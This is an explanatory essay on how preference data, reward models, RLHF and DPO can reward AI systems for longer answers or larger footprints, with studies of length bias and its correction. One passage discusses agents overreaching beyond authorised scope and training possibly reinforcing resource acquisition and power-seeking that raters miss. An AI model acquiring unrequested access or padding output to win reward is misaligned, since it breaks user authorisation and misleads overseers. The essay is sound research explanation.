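# Whether human preference data rewards AI systems for doing more or doing less

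## What is preference data, and what does it mean for an agent to do more or less?

Preference data is a record of judgments about an AI system's outputs. Most often, a person reads a language model's two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Other records come from ordinary use, such as a thumbs-up on a single answer or a log of whether a programmer accepted or rejected an edit the system proposed. Developers use these records in training so that the system produces more of what people chose. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says these methods are appealing because they work for goals that nobody can write down exactly. It also helps that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

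Many language models now work as agents that can run commands, edit files, search the web and send messages on a user's behalf. A judgment about which of two of their outputs is better covers what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Almost every request leaves open how much the agent should do. An agent's footprint is how much it does, counted in words, changes, tool calls, resources, access and side effects. Preference data can push that footprint up or down.

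Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a loop that skips the last item of a list, and the cause is a "<" that should be "<=". Run twice on this request, the agent might return two different results. In one, it corrects the character and stops. In the other, it also splits the surrounding function in two (a refactor, meaning a reorganisation of code that is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged), renames a variable and adds three tests. Both results fix the bug. Which is better depends on things a stranger to the project can't easily know, such as whether the tests will catch a later mistake or the new name will clash with a colleague's unfinished work.

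### From a comparison to a score

A rater who sees the two results side by side and clicks on the large fix has made a pairwise comparison. The training record contains the request, the chosen output and the rejected output. Raters often also record how strongly they prefer one output. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale in some early work that doesn't allow ties. Developers mostly discard the strength and keep only the direction, so a rater who barely leaned towards the large fix and a rater who loved it produce the same record. Meta used the strength of each preference in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. The chosen output is only better than the alternative shown, and may not be correct or even good. If both outputs rewrite half the file, the less sprawling one counts as the good example, and a one-line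 fix can't be chosen because the agent never wrote one.

To turn many such records into something a training process can aim at, developers train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which reads a request and an output and returns one number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, links these numbers to choices. It sets the chance that A beats B to the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

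P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives two fixes equal scores, it predicts that raters will pick each one 50% of the time. If it scores the large fix 0.3 above the small one, it predicts that they will pick the large fix 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57.4%, of the time. If three in four raters pick the large fix, the matching score gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option that was chosen. With a gap of 0.3, the penalty is 0.55 if raters chose the large fix and 0.85 if they chose the small one.

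Only the differences between scores affect a reward model's predictions, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. This is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and not as an absolute measure. The score reflects whatever the raters responded to in the examples they saw. With the two bug fixes, that could be the tests, the tidier function, the clearer name or just an impression of effort, and one click doesn't show which. A reward model can distinguish these only if other comparisons do, for example pairs in which one output has tests but no refactor. If useful extras and mere bulk always appear together in the data, the model rewards both.

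The rater can also be an AI judge, a language model that receives the request, the two outputs and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The prompt instructs the judge to weigh depth and level of detail, among other qualities, but to ignore length, which is difficult because more detail usually takes more words. AI judgments cost much less than human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that they are also less noisy but more biased, meaning that an AI judge tends to repeat the same errors, while people's errors vary more. Either kind of rater might show length bias, which is a preference for the longer output that its extra content does not justify.

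### What training does with the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the rater. The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This repeats over many thousands of requests. Training for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Because the reward model is only a proxy, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty.

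That setting, β, determines how strongly a slight preference among raters affects the trained model. Lambert derives the exact solution to the training problem, in which the model produces each output with its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the agent was equally likely to write the small fix and the large fix before training, and the large fix scores 0.3 higher, then with β at 1 the odds shift by a factor of e^0.3. The agent then writes the large fix 57.4% of the time, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds shift by a factor of e^3, about 20, and it writes the large fix about 95% of the time. Real training stops short of the exact solution, and β differs from project to project, but a slight preference among raters can still become a nearly constant behavior in the trained system.

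Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The rewards determine the ideal model's probabilities, so they can also be expressed in terms of those probabilities. This lets the Bradley–Terry formula take the language model's own probabilities as its input, so DPO can train directly on the preference pairs. Each training step makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected output less likely, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In the bug example, DPO would make the correct one-line fix less likely because it was the rejected output.

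Outcome-graded training needs no rater, because a check of the result supplies the reward. In one of Lambert's examples, a model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. Unit tests, which are small programs, then compare the function's results with known answers. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. The small fix and the large fix would both score 1. Footprint affects this reward only when extra work changes the odds of passing.

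Most current systems learn from both human preferences and graded outcomes. Tülu 3, an open model with a fully published training recipe, learned from about a million preference pairs and then from about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for its step-by-step reasoning, started with large-scale outcome-graded training and used preference-based reward models only at the last stage. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, and their makers do not release full details. An outsider who sees one of these agents overdo a task therefore can't tell from its behavior alone which kind of training taught it to.

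### The dimensions of footprint

An agent can do more in several ways, which need not occur together. It can write more words in its answer or its summary of the work. It can change more lines and files. It can make more tool calls, such as running a command or fetching a page, and spend more computing time and money. It can use more access, such as passwords, folders and permissions. It can also leave more side effects, meaning changes to things the user didn't ask about.

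Most of these appear in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI counts purchases, sent emails, deleted files, wider permissions and delegation to another agent as side effects, and adds that even generating text uses a user's time and money. It wants long tasks to run within an agreed scope that sets what the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. Overreach is action beyond what a reasonable user would take the request to authorise. OpenAI forbids any action outside the agreed scope, even if it seems to be in the user's interest.

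None of this means that an agent should do as little as possible. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that the agent keeps asking users to confirm trivial steps, because users then learn to approve everything without looking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to take more initiative in filling in missing details while keeping real-world side effects under control.

The *Model Spec* includes an example in which the agent that does less writes more. A user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the reply that OpenAI approves of, the assistant offers to show a list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether that is all right. In the reply it disapproves of, the assistant writes one cheerful sentence and starts deleting in bulk. The restrained reply is several times as long,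 so a rater who favors long answers would pick it, while a rater who just wanted the inbox cleared might pick the other. Similarly, a coding agent that reads twenty files before changing one character makes many tool calls and a tiny edit, while an agent that guesses may make two calls and patch the wrong place.

The size of a patch, the set of edits an agent submits, is also a poor guide to how much of it was needed. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot coding agent with 18 models. They split each patch into blocks, then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks in Python, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who had solved the same problem. But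 61% of the extra edits were in test files and 13% in documentation, and only 21% were code. On average, 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% of the developers', though developers scored higher on a second measure that also covers behaviour the tests miss. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly ask for new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

In the bug example, three new tests and a refactor are therefore different kinds of "more". The tests that agents added caught 68% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted, against 46% for the tests already in the same files, so a reviewer might well welcome them. Unneeded code is harder to welcome because 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed changed how the program behaved. A rater who rewards tests encourages longer patches without obvious harm, but a reward model that has learned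 only that bigger patches win encourages unneeded code along with the tests.

Whether preference data rewards doing more or less matters for reasons beyond bloated patches, because a habit that earns reward across most training tasks can become a default. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises the worry that, since many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, training could consistently reinforce acquiring resources as a goal. An agent might not even need to plan for this to happen. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the rules of thumb that survive training because they are useful may include power-seeking ones, though it grants that such a system may be less drawn to extremes than one that plans towards a single goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a reason to worry less, which is that training will presumably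 select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe. But that depends on what raters notice, and an extra permission an agent gains on the way to a good result is easy to miss.

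## Do people choosing between two answers prefer the longer one?

People who compare two chat answers tend to pick the longer one. Most public preference data comes from chat, where answers are mostly words, the easiest part of an agent's footprint to count. The preference for longer answers is modest on average and varies a good deal with the question, the person and the platform. Its cause is harder to determine, since a click doesn't record why the rater made it.

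### What people choose

HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs of chat answers, seems at first to show almost no preference for longer answers. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen text was longer by only 2.87 words on average, or about 16 characters.

An average gap like this is hard to interpret without knowing how much the two answers in each pair differed in length. In most HH-RLHF pairs they are nearly the same length, so the chosen one can't be much longer even if raters prefer longer answers. If the answers always differed by 10 words, an average gap of 2.87 words would mean that the longer one won about 64% of the time. If they always differed by 50 words, the same gap would mean about 53%. Length does help somewhat in predicting these raters' choices. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model the length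 of each answer as a separate input, its ranking accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model mark which answer in each pair was more verbose, then checked how often people chose it. Their measure equals the share of pairs in which people chose the wordier answer minus the share in which they chose the terser one. It came to 0.16 over 10,000 conversations from the summer of 2024 on Chatbot Arena (now just Arena), a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. If one answer were wordier in every pair, that would be a 58–42 split in favor of the wordier answer.

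The preference for longer answers was about twice as strong in MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs. The measure was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts, meaning they chose the longer answer roughly 65% and 68% of the time.

None of these counts account for other differences between the two answers. The longer answer might also be the correct one, have clearer formatting, or come from a stronger model. To see how much length matters on its own, researchers have to test it alongside other features.

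### Length against other features

The most detailed attempt, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people from many countries talked to 21 language models. The paper analyses 29,347 answers that 1,396 of these people rated. Participants first filled in a survey about what mattered to them in an AI system's answers, then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

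Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same message from the same person, and they controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. They also measured eleven features besides length, including relevance to the question, coherence, use of lists and headings, and refusal language. Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher (standard error 0.31). Relevance added 3.69 points, lists and headings added 1.93, and refusal language lowered the score by 2.14. The length effect isn't just a penalty on dismissive answers, because the calculation accounts for refusals and irrelevance separately. It is still much smaller than the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation.

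The survey asked about factual accuracy, helpfulness, creativity, fluency, safety, range of viewpoints and fit with the participant's values, but not length. Chen and colleagues found that people's rankings of those qualities barely predicted how much they would reward a longer answer.

The comments participants wrote after each conversation were more useful. In them, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Detail was praised by 32% and brevity by 12%. Chen and colleagues found these comments with word-matching rules. In a human check, the rules appeared to catch only about a fifth of the real requests, so the true shares are probably higher. The rules missed requests for longer and shorter answers at similar rates, so the imbalance between them is more reliable than either percentage.

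The answers these people saw were short, with a median length of 57 words, because PRISM capped how much the models could write. Someone who wants a longer answer than that on a contested moral question may not want one ten times as long.

The effort to separate length from quality on Arena began when LMSYS, which ran the site, worried that models were climbing its leaderboard by writing long, heavily formatted answers. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS gave length its own score, alongside each model's, in the Bradley–Terry formula it used for the rankings. The input was the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 words against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a tiny one. LMSYS did the same for headings, bold text and lists.

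Length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. This means that one unit of the rescaled length difference turns an even match into a 56–44 one in favor of the longer answer. Leaving out the formatting features only raised the length coefficient to 0.267, so the effect of length wasn't explained by formatting. Adjusting the rankings for length and formatting dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

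*chatbot arena analysis*, a personal blog post by ascl1u, gives more recent figures from a release of 140,000 Arena text votes. The weight on word count was 0.58 across all the votes, but 0.14 when the two models were evenly matched. (LMSYS used a different scale, so its 0.249 can't be compared directly with 0.14.) Much of the raw link between length and winning on Arena therefore seems to come from lopsided matches, in which the stronger model also writes more.

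Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no new coefficient for length between late April and October 2026, and no change to how the site controls for length. But in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These chats bring longer and harder questions and more coding, so the 2024 coefficient describes a different mix of questions from the one Arena has now. Arena also found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation, and it now corrects for both.

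Other leaderboards also adjust for length. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ranks models by user votes on a platform called Showdown. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and loading time.

### Which questions, which people, which platform

People reward length more for some questions than for others. In PRISM, the weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of extra length in the participant's own message, and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. This may be because people want complete answers, since a long message usually gives the model more to respond to and a controversial topic has more sides to cover, but other explanations are possible.

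People also differ in how much they favor length. Chen and colleagues estimated the average reward for length at 0.23 and the standard deviation between people at 0.17, both relative to the spread of each person's ratings. If individual tastes follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter answer. They are hard to identify from their ratings, because most participants held only about six conversations and the estimates for any one person were mostly noise. Their requests are a better guide, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

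Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that people reward when length is equal. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven datasets, then measured how each difference affected the chance of winning. Among Arena voters, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, another dataset of rated conversations, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points, though an estimated 18% of raters there preferred paragraphs. Much of the apparent preference for "more" in chat is a preference for visible structure, which word counts don't measure.

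Many of the other preferences that Movva and colleagues found reverse from one platform to another. Jokes help an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. With length held equal, raters in HH-RLHF also favoured answers that gave advice straight away over answers that asked a clarifying question, by 7 points. That preference concerns how much a system does before checking with the user.

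Many developers mix several datasets, and so average over groups with different tastes. The preference for longer answers is more consistent across datasets than most preferences. Findeis and colleagues found it in Arena, MultiPref and PRISM, though it was much stronger in MultiPref.

### Why people might prefer length

One explanation is that longer answers contain more. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for detail. The PRISM comments fit this explanation well. So does the drop in ascl1u's figure when the models are evenly matched, because it means that part of the apparent preference for length was a preference for better models. LMSYS made the same point about its own results. A worked explanation of a reasoning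 problem makes an answer both longer and better, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate the two effects.

Readers who can't easily check an answer may also take its length as a sign of effort or knowledge. Chen and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, but an answer's density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how much information it contains for its length, was almost unrelated to how factual they thought it was. A long answer can contain more facts in total without being dense, but participants' sense of how informative an answer was followed its length much more closely than its density.

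If people use length as a cue for quality, it should sway them less when they know the subject. In MultiPref, experts favoured verbosity less than non-experts, but only by 0.05 to 0.07 on a scale where both groups leaned heavily towards it. Either expertise does little to reduce the bias, or most of the preference is a reasonable response to content. Wu and Aji tested the cue more directly in *Style Over Substance* by showing crowd workers and experts answers with deliberate flaws. The raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. But an answer can be too short to address the question, so a low score for it isn't proof of bias.

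Someone who wants more content should care how much longer an answer is, while someone using length as a cue may notice only which answer is longer. The evidence is split. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons between answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. They chose it 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest (at most 337 words), 65.7% when it was largest (at least 962 words), and up to 70.7% in between, with no clear trend. Yang and colleagues consider this compatible with lawyers responding more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

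*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and AI judges rate answers in several languages, found that people's preference for the longer answer grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words.

The remaining explanation is that long answers don't burden raters the way they burden real users. Raters pick an answer and move on, whereas a real user may have to search a page of text for the one useful sentence. This can't explain much in PRISM, since reading 57 words takes a few seconds and a rater who fully considered that time would hardly choose differently. It is more plausible for long documents. The lawyers in the *JudgmentBench* study did not turn against the longer answer even when it was longer by a thousand words or more, and they didn't have to send it to a client or bill anyone for the time it took to read.

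Only *PARIKSHA* hints at a limit, because its preference for longer answers was weaker when the difference in length was large. But the paper suggests this may be because the models were poor at some of the languages and their longest answers could have contained gibberish.

None of these studies varied the effort of reading to see whether preferences changed. A direct test would have people use the answer they chose, or charge them for time spent on it. Developers in coding chats come closest to this test because they have to act on what they read, and they tend to favour shorter explanations.

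### How large the preference is when content is held fixed

The closest thing to an experiment is a follow-up that Yang and colleagues ran on their legal data. They brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them pairs they had already judged. The only change was that the model had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the rewritten one had about 1,800.

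Over 300 judgments, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The lawyers now preferred the worse answer more often than not.

To split the effect, Yang and colleagues assumed that quality and length each add a fixed number of points to an even chance, and that the rewrite reverses only the length part:

- before the rewrite, win rate = 50 + Q + L
- after the rewrite, win rate = 50 + Q − L

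Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points for length and Q = 7.0 points for quality. About two-thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage was therefore associated with their length. By the same arithmetic, the longer of two equally good answers would win about 63% of the time. The 95% interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, so that win rate could be from about 56% to 71%. This range is too narrow because it doesn't account for similarities between answers to the same legal task.

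The 63% is also more likely to overestimate pure length bias than to underestimate it. The model wrote new text rather than padding the weaker answers with empty sentences, and a legal memo with 800 more words may well contain analysis that the shorter one lacked. Yang and colleagues say their method can't separate a bias towards length from a fair response to substance. The 63% could also be too low if stretching the answers made them worse.

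The preference for length is weaker when answers are shorter and more ordinary. In later turns of the PRISM conversations, participants chose between two answers from the same model, which removes most differences in general quality. The reward for length there was 1.84 points per standard deviation, a third of the earlier figure. Predictions based on all twelve features, with weights learned from the opening answers, matched the participants' choices only 54.8% of the time. Length alone would probably do no better. LMSYS's coefficient for Arena, which adjusts for each model's strength but not each answer's content, corresponds to a win rate of about 56% for an answer one unit longer.

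A reasonable estimate is that the longer of two equally good answers wins about 55% of the time in general chat, and may win 60% or more in long professional documents. The chat figure is less secure because it comes from past votes rather than an experiment. Nobody in these studies showed people the same content at two lengths, so unmeasured differences in substance could explain part of the longer answer's advantage in chat, and the true preference for length alone could be close to zero.

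## Do AI judges and reward models magnify the preference for length?

AI judges and reward models can magnify the preference for length, and so can training, even when the reward model copies its raters exactly. In general chat, the longer of two equally good answers wins perhaps 55% of the time. Training can widen that small edge because it searches for the highest-scoring outputs and so repeatedly favors anything that adds a little to the score. A reward model or AI judge may also add its own distortion, which has changed since 2023. At least one older reward model scores padding highly, while several recent ones penalize it so heavily that they sometimes rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

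### How a small edge grows

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as r = q + 0.3 × L, where q is the answer's quality and L is its length. Across the answers a language model might write to one request, q and L are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Raters who follow this formula hardly seem to care about length. If two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, their scores differ by 0.3, as the two bug fixes' scores did earlier, so the longer answer wins 57.4% of comparisons. In random pairs, where quality also varies, the longer answer wins about 56% of the time.

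The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For n = 16, the effect on length takes three steps to work out:

1. The variances of the two independent parts add up to 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.044.
2. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.77 × 1.044 = 1.84.
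3. Each point of score comes with 0.3/1.09 = 0.275 standard deviations of extra length, on average, and 1/1.09 = 0.917 of extra quality. The winner is therefore about 0.51 standard deviations longer than a typical answer, and 1.69 better.

If answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the winners average about 230. A winner is longer than a new, unselected answer about 64% of the time, while raters favour the longer of two random answers 56% of the time. Winners are 0.30 standard deviations longer than the average answer with 4 samples, and 0.67 longer with 64. If the developer trains the model to write like the winners and repeats the process, each round adds about another half a standard deviation, provided the answers stay as varied.

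In this example quality improves far more than length, but only because the model's answers differ a lot in quality. If the spread in quality among its 16 answers were 0.3 instead of 1, and their lengths varied as much as before, length would account for half of the variation in scores, and the winner would be 1.25 standard deviations longer than average. Reinforcement learning has the same imbalance. In the exact solution described earlier, average length rises by 0.3/β standard deviations and average quality by 1/β. If β is 0.1, that means 3 standard deviations of length and 10 of quality. A model can easily write much longer answers, but it can't become ten standard deviations better, so in practice length may account for a larger share of the gain than the formula implies.

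With best-of-16 sampling, the gain in length, in standard deviations, is 1.77 times the correlation between score and length among answers to the same request. In the example, that correlation is 0.287. The same formula works for anything that varies roughly like a bell curve, including the number of lines an agent changes.

### Why a reward model gives weight to length

The 0.3 could accurately reflect what raters like, but a reward model can also learn it from raters who ignore length. Suppose raters choose on quality alone, longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.3), and the reward model can't check facts and so can't measure quality directly. If it has only length to go on, its best estimate of quality is 0.3 times length. This estimate works on the training data but stops working once the language model adds words to raise its score, because the extra words no longer come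 with extra quality.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this problem in a simplified linear version of DPO training. They distinguish features that determine an answer's real value from spurious features, which only tend to accompany that value. A spurious feature can gain weight because the chosen answers have more of it on average, or because it is correlated with a valuable feature and is credited with some of that feature's effect. Both causes depend on how the pairs were made, so more pairs from the same source won't remove them.

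However, the two effects have opposite signs in the solution, and they cancel if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula on quality alone and the model measures quality perfectly. Length then gets no weight, no matter how strongly it correlates with quality. In this linear setting, a reward model therefore learns to favour length if raters favour it themselves or if the model measures quality badly.

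Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether models exaggerate what people like. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A second rewrite produced a matching plain version, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Reward models and AI judges chose between the two, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

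The models chose the padded answer 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Those averages don't isolate length, and the reward models disagreed with people most over jargon and vagueness, where they went against the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Length was one of the two features on which the AI judges disagreed with people most.

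Jargon is the clearest sign of magnification. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it. The trained models favoured jargon far more than the people in the experiment did. For lists, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of training pairs where only one answer was structured, while the models chose it 89.5% of the time in the experiment. This gap probably reflects cleaner pairs in the experiment rather than a distortion, since people in the experiment liked lists about as much as the models did.

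### What the early experiments found

Singhal, Xu and colleagues gave the first detailed account of length in human-feedback training in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to web questions, upvotes on a technical question site, and conversations with automatically generated preferences. Reinforcement learning lengthened the answers in all three cases, and the average answer to the web questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write).

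They then sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If training had improved answers in other ways, rewards should have risen among answers of similar length. Only 2% of the total gain remained on the web questions, compared with 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

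In the most striking experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that used only the answer's length and was highest at a chosen target. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with the model before training:

| Preference data | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% |
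| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated raters may have favoured length themselves, but length alone doesn't explain the raters' choices. When the researchers skipped training and took the longest of eight answers, the win rates were 48%, 57% and 52%, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained ones on web questions and conversations. They guess that the penalty for moving away from the starting model during training prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. Either way, training for length alone gave most of the benefit of the learned reward models.

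In the same year, Saito and colleagues reported that AI judges also favour wordy answers. This matters for training because many developers use AI judges to label their preference data.

### Judges and reward models since then

The length bias of AI judges now depends on the judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

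| Judge | Length bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 comes from a difference of six judgments, so it is weak evidence of a preference for short answers. The gap between Llama and GPT-4o is much harder to attribute to chance. The paper's list of main claims includes a preference for brevity in all five models, which these figures contradict. In another 25 pairs, where one answer had been cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Even the judges that don't favour padding therefore favour longer answers when the length is needed. Most judges were biased more by formatting than by length. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

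Reward models have changed more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested them on grade-school maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. For each problem they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a verbose version of the same correct answer (477). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

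| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were similar in length. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose answers came from their length. The four newer models could recognise correct answers, but padding made them 7.5 to 25 percentage points less accurate. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and note that developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long answers.

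On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the newer models' scores still rose with length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa), so they don't prefer short answers in general. Some of this correlation may be justified, since the longer answers there may well be better. Marking down a padded maths solution is also reasonable, unless the model then ranks a wrong answer above it.

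The effect of best-of-n sampling on length depends on the correlation between score and length among answers to the same request. On a set of general instructions, with 64 answers to each, this correlation averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models. By the shortcut above, best-of-16 sampling would change length by about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly a third of the change in the worked example, and would not always make answers longer.

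Training results also suggest that the effect has shrunk. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning with one of the newer reward models raised the average answer from 192 to 204 tokens, while Singhal and colleagues saw a jump from 100 to 230. The two experiments used different models and amounts of training, and a limit of 256 tokens left less room for growth in the later one. All of these reward models are public, and those behind the leading chat systems may behave differently.

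### What the corrections cost

The most direct correction is to subtract points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed to improve the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated raters preferred the penalised model's answers to those of the model trained without a penalty only 44% of the time. The researchers also tried discarding long answers during training, rescaling the rewards and holding the model closer to its starting point. Where these methods worked at all, answers were usually shorter than with standard training but always longer than before training.

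Another approach is to balance the preference data, so that for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as it loses. This nearly removed the link between reward and length on web questions and technical questions, but it made the reward models worse at predicting which answer people had preferred. Their accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on web questions, barely better than guessing, and from 70% to 61.9% on technical ones. On conversations, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1% and the link with length hardly changed. Balancing also removes some real preferences. If people want fuller answers to hard questions, a reward model that can't use length loses a valid clue.

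Bharadwaj and colleagues used a more targeted method, training reward models on counterfactual pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a particular bias, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the original winner. This reduced the models' disagreement with people about length by 3.4 percentage points. Across all five features, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, so training against them overcorrected. The method teaches a model to reject padded answers, but it may be better to teach it to ignore padding.

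Fein and colleagues correct for verbosity without retraining the reward model. They average the model's internal activity after verbose correct answers and after concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. They then remove that component before the model produces a score. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose correct answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that it relied on little besides length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They built the correction from maths answers, where length can change while correctness stays fixed. In advice or essays, it is much harder to tell which extra words are padding.

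### Training on ties

Ties are meant to teach a reward model or a DPO-trained model to ignore length. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature such as length, with each answer labelled the winner half the time. The penalty for a tie is lowest when the model gives both answers the same score. In the worked example, a tie between answers one standard deviation apart in length starts with a score gap of 0.3, which training pushes towards zero. The push is about four times as strong if the answers are two standard deviations apart. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally.

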